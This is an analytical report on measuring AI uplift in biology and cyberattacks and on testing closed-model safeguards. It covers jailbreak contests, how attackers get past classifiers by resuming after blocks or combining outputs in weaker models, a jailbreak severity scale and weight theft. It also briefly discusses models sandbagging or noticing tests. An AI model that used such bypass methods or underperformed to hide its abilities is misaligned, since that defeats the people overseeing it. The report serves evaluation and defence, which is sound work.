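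This is strong evidence that models help beginners answer difficult biology questions, but participants knew whether they had a model, which could have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions posted online. The ratio is also a poor measure of danger without the starting rate, because a fourfold improvement could be a rise from 1 to 4 per cent or from 20 to 80 per cent.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

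Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest and longest trial of model uplift for novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were turned off.

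The participants worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used models.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped with one of the tasks, growing cells, at which 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and tended to get further through the other tasks, even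 when they did not finish.

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues with models of the same generation, so better models cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' participants gave answers on a computer, while Hong and colleagues' had to handle equipment and keep cells alive for weeks. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches a manual skill better than reading instructions. Models also gave many wrong answers on one of the central tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

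The laboratory result should not reassure anyone much about current models, because the trial ended in August 2025 and 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, which might have helped them spot mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, they supplied the laboratory and its materials and let participants do the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and combine the steps. Even a high success rate would therefore not have shown that a beginner could make a weapon.

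### What a small trial cannot rule out

Suppose 5 per cent of beginners can complete a dangerous task without a new model and 15 per cent can with it. Officials would consider an increase of 10 percentage points unacceptable, but they do not know the true rates. They run a trial with 20 people in each group and use the same statistical test as Hong and colleagues, a one-sided Fisher's exact test. They count a higher success rate with the model as significant if a difference at least that large would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time when the model has no effect.

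With such small groups, the people with the model need at least five successes for the difference to be statistically significant if the others have none, six if the others have one, and eight if the others have two. The most likely result is three successes against one, well short of the six required. The probabilities of all the significant results add up to about 9 per cent. This is the trial's power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and it means the officials would miss the danger about 91 times in 100.

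If the researchers then reported that the trial had found "no significant difference", the report would be true, but they would have learned almost nothing. If they had initially thought the model equally likely to have this dangerous effect or no effect at all, the result would lower the probability of danger only from 50 per cent to about 48. They would need roughly 130 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

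The laboratory trial had almost four times as many participants as this invented one but had the same problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but only nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

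The researchers estimated the ratio of the two groups' success rates at 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. When the researchers combined evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A doubling therefore remains possible, but a fourfold effect on such tasks is probably ruled out, at least with the models and users of 2025.

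A regulator could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what increase would be unacceptable and requiring a trial precise enough to rule it out. In the invented example, three successes against one gives a confidence interval of about −11 to +31 percentage points for the difference. The developer could not use that result to show that the increase was below 10 points, nor could the official use it to show that the increase was above 10.

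### Biology tests in developers' system cards

Developers have tested newer models on biology, though mostly with small groups. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctoral-level training and no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would make it fail.

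Plans by twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and plans by ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of a control group of six people who had only the internet. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card's evaluations, average scores ranged from 27 per cent of the available points for the control group to 68 per cent for the model working alone.

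A trial this small can detect a very large benefit but cannot measure it precisely. Ten people in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may not have been worse, because the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later ones had three. Differences in talent between such small groups could also have affected the results.

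Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and no group came close to that. The best individual plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even a perfect written protocol would be far from successful laboratory work. The control group had current internet access, while Anthropic's weapons evaluations measure uplift against the tools of 2023, so the trial's baseline may differ slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy.

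#### Expert ratings

In red-teaming, Anthropic asks specialists to develop a dangerous scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, giving it a median score of 2 and no 4s. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given it a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign that the model might help skilled teams create new kinds of weapon.

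Experts making these ratings can use knowledge that is not built into any automated test, but the results depend on who does the rating. When three chemistry experts assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, so an average would not reflect any of their opinions. Experts may also undervalue help that a beginner needs, or overvalue answers outside their field because they cannot see the mistakes.

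#### Beneficial tasks as substitutes

Anthropic also uses beneficial tasks that need similar skills. In June it reported an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, planned how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a general microbiologist, and three had a specialist in plant disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

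The result suggests that Mythos 5 can substitute for some specialist knowledge, and Anthropic called it the strongest signal from any single evaluation that the model could help with new weapons. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed an average of 72.5 working days without AI to do what they did in 16 hours. But no team worked without the model, so the time saved was not measured.

In September, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only two or three teams of each kind, one talented biologist could change the result. The specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed, which suggests that their knowledge still mattered.

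The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes larger exercises on other topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought the work would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stayed below Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, but objects that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed it.

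That objection matters even more for a government. A company can make a sensible decision from a mixture of ratings and scores, but a developer whose model a government has blocked will want to know which result led to the block. Anthropic has said it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, for helping people with basic training make known weapons, but it applies the stricter protections anyway.

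### Simulated attacks on networks

Cybersecurity evaluators can safely let a model carry out a complete attack because they can build the target themselves, so most of their tests measure what a model can do alone. These tests show uplift only indirectly, by comparison with other models, and do not measure how much better a human attacker would do with the model's help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must get through a simulated network step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

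AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system.

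| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. But even one success shows that the model can do the task, and an attacker who fails can try again. At a 30 per cent success rate, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

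In a real company, the first failure might alert the security team. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

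These results can also understate a model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt at the range after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving near that cutoff, so a criminal who paid for more tokens might get further. A regulator who sets a limit on attack ability must also specify the computing budget, because the budget could determine whether a model passes.

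#### Comparisons with other models

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an AISI range. Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, because GPT-5.5 matches it on several cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that benchmarks can hide a difference once both models score near the maximum. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the two models scored nearly 100 per cent on AISI's narrower tasks. Only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which is some evidence that the two differ more than those scores suggest.

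The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has focused on how close open-weight models come to closed ones. In July it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model whose weights became public on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

AISI reached a similar conclusion on narrow tasks, but found that GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its cyber ranges, which test long attacks. The open model was thus about four months behind on narrow tasks and about seven months behind on long attacks. An official who looked only at narrow tasks would overestimate what open-weight models can already do in a long attack, and so underestimate what a new closed model adds.

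CAISI later tested Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model, on ExploitBench, a benchmark that records how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, higher than GLM-5.2. Counting partial progress helps show improvement before a model can complete the whole task, but this score does not mean that about a third of real attacks would succeed.

Even a good comparison becomes outdated quickly. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

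### Flaws in real software

Searching real software for flaws is a more realistic test than attacking a simulated network, because an attacker might use the flaws found. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a rapid rise in the number of flaws found by AI. Through most of 2025, reports of such flaws came in single or double digits. Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software, and Anthropic reports that Mythos has found thousands of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system.

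These discoveries are impressive, but the counts are a poor measure of uplift. A company that searches twice as much software will usually find more flaws, even with the same model. To compare two models fairly, evaluators would give each the same programs, time and computing power, and include an ordinary flaw-finding tool in the comparison. They would also check which flaws an attacker could exploit, since finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it.

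Developers have tried to make such comparisons more regular. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on five cyber evaluations, including one based on Firefox 147 and another on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. It also used ExploitBench, as CAISI does. Sharing a benchmark makes results easier to compare, provided testers give the models similar tools and budgets.

### Open-weight models trained to do harm

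Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a test of the original version may miss what a retrained version could do. OpenAI developed a way to test for this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained versions of its own model to be as dangerous as possible and tested those.

In biology, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI kept both versions inside the company.

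OpenAI used this procedure to answer two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether the larger model could reach the "High" danger level in the company's safety framework. It did not, and even after the harmful training it did worse than the closed model o3, which was also below that level. The second was whether the release would add much to what people could do with other open models. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities without substantially advancing them.

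OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers, so its test was stricter than one using only publicly available methods. The result is still only an estimate of the worst case, because attackers can keep trying for years and someone may find a more effective way to train the model. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. Outsiders can repeat the test on the public weights, but only after the release.

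The result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about newer open-weight models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's general abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out eight months after o3, and Kimi K3 was stronger still at cyber tasks. Testing GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 with the same method could produce a much more worrying result. A regulator would want scores from before and after harmful training, to see what the model can do as built and what it might do once an attacker has retrained it.

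Developers of closed models often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, from which they have removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. This test shows what the model can do if its refusals fail, but it is weaker than OpenAI's because the model receives no extra training in dangerous skills.

### Models that underperform or notice a test

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability but did not use it, most simply because it refused. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on their own on one set of virology tasks, they counted each refusal as zero. This fairly measures what a user would get from the model on the first try, but not what the model could do after a successful jailbreak.

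Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which is meant not to refuse, still refused or did worse than it could on a small share of biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is plausible if the failures were scattered, but they would matter more if they occurred on the tasks closest to making a weapon.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Evaluators will overestimate how safe it is with real users if it behaves more cautiously during tests, and underestimate its ability if it deliberately does badly on a dangerous task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

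Evaluators can look for underperformance by giving a model harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. If it solved 80 per cent of the harmless tasks but only 30 per cent of equally difficult dangerous ones, they would have reason to suspect that it was underperforming. If its score then jumped after brief training on the dangerous tasks, that would suggest it already had the ability, although the training might also have taught it something new.

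Evaluators need to read the record of what a model did as well as its score. In one comparison of two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models 122 times and found behaviour it had not authorised, which a table of completed tasks would not have shown.

For these reasons, a failure on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success. Mythos Preview could not have completed a 32-step network takeover by luck, but its failure at Cooling Tower in April was a poor guide to what a later version could do. A regulator who relies on a low score to approve a release should ask how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed.

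## How reliable the safeguards on a closed model must be

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but an attacker has to get past them. The danger of releasing a closed model therefore depends on how often its safeguards fail, how much an attacker gains when they do, and how soon the developer notices.

### How the safeguards combine

Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 in case the model's trained refusals fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it and helps decide whether to block the request. A weaker Claude model usually answers blocked requests instead.

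In July Anthropic explained which cyber requests it wants the classifiers to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
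| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic's "safety margin" consists mostly of blocked requests in the low-risk category. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Classifiers cannot easily separate legitimate from malicious requests in the high-risk category, because a security tester with the target owner's permission may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. Anthropic therefore checks who some users are and places fewer restrictions on those it has vetted. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand these checks.

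Other safeguards work after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests. Staff can then close an attacker's account and retrain the classifiers to block the technique. Anthropic logs every time an employee looks at the data.

Layers like these are much stronger if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the classifiers miss one attack in 10 and later monitoring misses one in five. If the failures are unrelated, one attack in 50 escapes both, but if a disguise that fools the classifiers also fools the monitoring, as many as one in 10 could.

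### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock, and its categories include minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is probably harmless and that the classifiers would normally block only because of the safety margin. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind, because an attacker who has one does not need a new bypass at every step.

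Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, including the Amazon researchers' technique. But officials told Fox Business that this technique gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, which would make it a universal jailbreak, a far more serious kind.

### What a blocking rate leaves out

If a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

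1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a classifier blocks 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Without account closures, the classifier would have to block 99.9 per cent of attempts to keep the chance that low. But an attacker who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts again, so closures work only if new accounts are hard to get.

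In practice, attempts to get past a safeguard are rarely independent. A classifier that recognises a request may block it every time, while an attacker who finds a technique that works may then succeed almost every time. A 99 per cent blocking rate could mean that every technique works once in 100 attempts, or that one technique in 100 always works. The second is much more dangerous once the working technique spreads.

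The rate also depends on the length of the task. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the classifier catches each step half the time. An attacker who must start over after any block has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finishing on a given attempt. One who can resume from the last successful step needs about 20 requests on average. About ten of those would be blocked, which could alert the developer's monitoring staff.

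### The cost of false alarms

A developer can block more attacks by making the classifiers stricter, but stricter classifiers also block more harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones.

A second check of the flagged requests reduces false alarms. If it clears 95 per cent of the false alarms but also 5 per cent of the real attacks, the system stops about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one, and the share of attacks it catches falls from 99 to 94 per cent.

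False alarms also make it harder to close accounts automatically. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, a programmer who makes 1,000 of them will be blocked ten times on average. If the developer closed every account after ten blocks, a little over half of such programmers would lose theirs. The developer therefore needs people to review the cases, or monitoring that can distinguish an attack from a series of false alarms.

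Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with false alarms must be lower. The average also doesn't show how blocks are spread across users. A biologist could find the model nearly unusable for work even if someone writing a novel never saw a block.

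Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the improvement was for everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still would not help with professional research in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

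A false alarm does less harm if the blocked request goes to a weaker model. A student who asks about cell division gets a good answer from either model, but a researcher who needs the stronger model's abilities gets much less from the weaker one.

### Tests of Fable 5's safeguards

When the government ordered the shutdown on 12 June, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic repeated on 30 June that nobody had found one.

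About 1,000 of those hours came from a public contest that paid people for jailbreaks. In roughly 100,000 attempts, contestants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific, fairly simple tasks, but no universal jailbreak. However, they were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

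Even for Fable 5, a run of 2,000 failures is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15 per cent per attempt. At that rate, another 2,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The contestants also could not run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and real attackers might be able to do both.

UK AISI made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using the time taken as a measure of how robust the safeguards were, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long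 tasks.

Whether AISI had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text unlocks many different requests. AISI's technique for single questions might qualify under that definition. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Davies reserves the term for jailbreaks that let someone carry out a harmful process over many interactions, and by that standard AISI had not yet succeeded. Anthropic was more careful in its launch announcement than in its later statement. It said in the announcement that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far".

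Other tests gave very different rates. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to try to make the models comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Most attacks failed, but the strongest one succeeded on 6.1 per cent of the requests to Fable 5 and 11.5 per cent of those to Opus 4.8. The table compares this result with others for Fable 5.

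| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An outside partner's single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, with up to 400 turns for each simple cyber task | Attacker completed 5% of tasks |
| The Italian institute's strongest automated attack | 6.1% of requests succeeded |
| ExploitBench tasks, run to measure ability | Safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns |
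| The Amazon technique, after Anthropic trained a new classifier | Blocked in over 99% of cases |

None of these figures alone measures how reliable Fable 5's safeguards are. The automated attacker's 5 per cent result is far below the 57 per cent it achieved against Opus 4.8, but Anthropic describes some of the tasks as simple and useful to defenders. In the ExploitBench runs, the safeguards caught over 99 per cent of cases, but usually after the model had worked for some time. That delay could matter in a real attack if the model produced something useful before the safeguards intervened.

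The result for the new classifier is the narrowest. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the technique it then blocked, so the figure shows that the company can repair a known gap but is weak evidence about the next technique. CAISI's judgement that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong carries some weight because its researchers tested them, but Anthropic made that judgement public, without any figures.

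Not everyone agreed that the model had resisted jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that an AI hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, and that Anthropic replied it wasn't a real one. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 from the first day. By the same count, 130 had worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The shutdown cut 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 short, so more than 11 may have worked on it.

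#### Findings since June

Outside testers tried again with Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, sent it more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In four of them the testers got an exploit, but a weaker model had done the essential work of turning Fable 5.1's mostly harmless output into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. The finding still shows a limit of any classifier that judges each request separately, since an attacker can combine the outputs elsewhere.

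### How long a bypass takes to find

UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, though they have become harder to find in some models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

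| Safeguards tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some earlier models, 2025 | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Some models six months later | 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
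| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The January and April results come from CNAS. In February, AISI published a new automated method of attack, which CNAS says made jailbreaks once again easier to find. Newer attacks may defeat a safeguard within a day even if it withstood 1,700 hours of older ones, so a regulator who relied on test results would have to repeat the tests.

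The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is testing. Contestants spent about 1,000 hours on safeguards like Fable 5's without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts made substantial progress in a few days. A government worried about foreign intelligence services should give much more weight to the experts' results. The contest is better evidence about ordinary criminals, who have less skill and time.

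More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. Davies found that a model's general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and he attributed the improvements to engineering work. Developers have concentrated that work on certain dangers. AISI took five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a regulator should ask for test results on the particular harm it fears.

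Seven hours of expert work might cost $1,400 at $200 an hour, which would hardly deter a gang that expects a large ransom. The need for expertise would stop many beginners, who could not do the work themselves or judge whom to pay for it. Attempts to get past the safeguards may also be noticed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers sending thousands of automated prompts to one system before it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. A criminal who sent that many prompts to a well-monitored model could lose the account before getting an answer. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

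Once someone has found a jailbreak, anyone who receives a copy can use it with almost no effort. The time it takes to find a jailbreak is therefore a good measure of protection only while the jailbreak stays secret.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe the seriousness of the Amazon finding. In July Anthropic published a draft scale running from CJS-0, for a finding of no real consequence, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

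- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if a narrow technique has revealed a serious flaw in software that many people use.

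One hypothetical jailbreak might get a model to list flaws in computer code, while another might get the same model to write attacks on power stations and other industrial systems.

| | Code jailbreak | Industrial jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free tools find the same flaws | Highest, because it speeds up even leading experts |
| Breadth | Works on most programs | Works on most kinds of attack |
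| Ease of weaponisation | Works with one prompt | Takes a week of skilled work |
| Discoverability | Already on social media | Known only to one trusted tester |
| Initial level | CJS-0 | Below the maximum, because the last two scores are low |

The scale correctly ranks the code jailbreak below the industrial one, although the code jailbreak would probably get more press coverage because anybody could try it and post the result. The industrial jailbreak shows a weakness of adding the scores, because its secrecy lowers the total even though the ability is very dangerous. If the tester's notes leaked, the discoverability score would jump to its maximum without any change in the model. Assessors would do better to raise the level before that happened, as the rules allow.

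The score also depends on the baseline. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic and the officials disagreed about the capability gain. Someone would still have had to test the technique on harder tasks. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this for every serious report, trying the attack on models across the industry. CNAS's four questions are similar to Anthropic's, but one is whether the jailbreak works only on single questions or also on long tasks. The answer would have shown what AISI had and had not achieved with Fable 5.

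Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff have used for two decades to rate software flaws. By September, Anthropic was using the scale in its reports but still called it "our jailbreak severity framework" rather than an industry standard.

Anthropic's wording changed along with the scale. In June it said that no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it said that it had found no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical-severity jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use. The September statement rules out less than the June one, because a universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might fall below critical severity.

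### Residual risk and stolen weights

Multiplying the risk without safeguards by the share of attackers who get past them gives an estimate of the residual risk. In the earlier example, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model they could use freely would add 0.04 attacks a year. If safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the model adds 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 250 years.

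Suppose that once a year someone publishes a universal jailbreak that lets every group through until the developer repairs it. If the repair takes three days, the expected number of attacks per year rises only to about 0.0043. If it takes 90 days, the number rises to about 0.013, or one attack every 78 years. Quick repair can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the blocking rate.

This assumes the groups' attempts are spread evenly over the year. Groups waiting for a jailbreak would all use it in the three days, and the developer could not take back the answers they received. Fixing the jailbreak works better against attackers who need the model throughout a long operation, as many hackers would, than against those who need a few crucial answers.

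The calculation also assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Only the trained refusals would remain, and the thief could try to remove those. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who stole the weights of the more restricted product would also have those of the less restricted one. Anthropic therefore paired measures against misuse with measures against theft in its 2025 report on stricter protections.

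Even a small chance of theft can add substantially to the risk from a closed model. In the weapons example, the model adds an expected 0.04 attacks over ten years if its safeguards keep stopping nine groups in ten. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that someone steals the weights and publishes them, the expected number nearly doubles, to about 0.08. Theft then accounts for almost half the risk, which a regulator would miss by examining only jailbreaks.

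Blocking a model's release would not remove the danger of theft, because the weights of an unreleased model can be stolen too. A government that fears theft has to require better security whether or not it allows the release. Release does give rivals another way to copy a closed model, which is to train their own model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 to guard against distillation, partly because the copy might have no safeguards.

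### Whether to demand perfect safeguards

Anthropic argued in June that recalling a model over a narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to the whole industry. The evidence supports this if the standard is that no jailbreak may exist, because AISI has broken the safeguards on every system it has tested, and CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle. A rule that covered only new releases would also leave older and often less protected models on the market. It would have blocked Fable 5, for which 0DIN counted 11 working jailbreaks, while people continued to use Opus 4.7, for which it counted 130.

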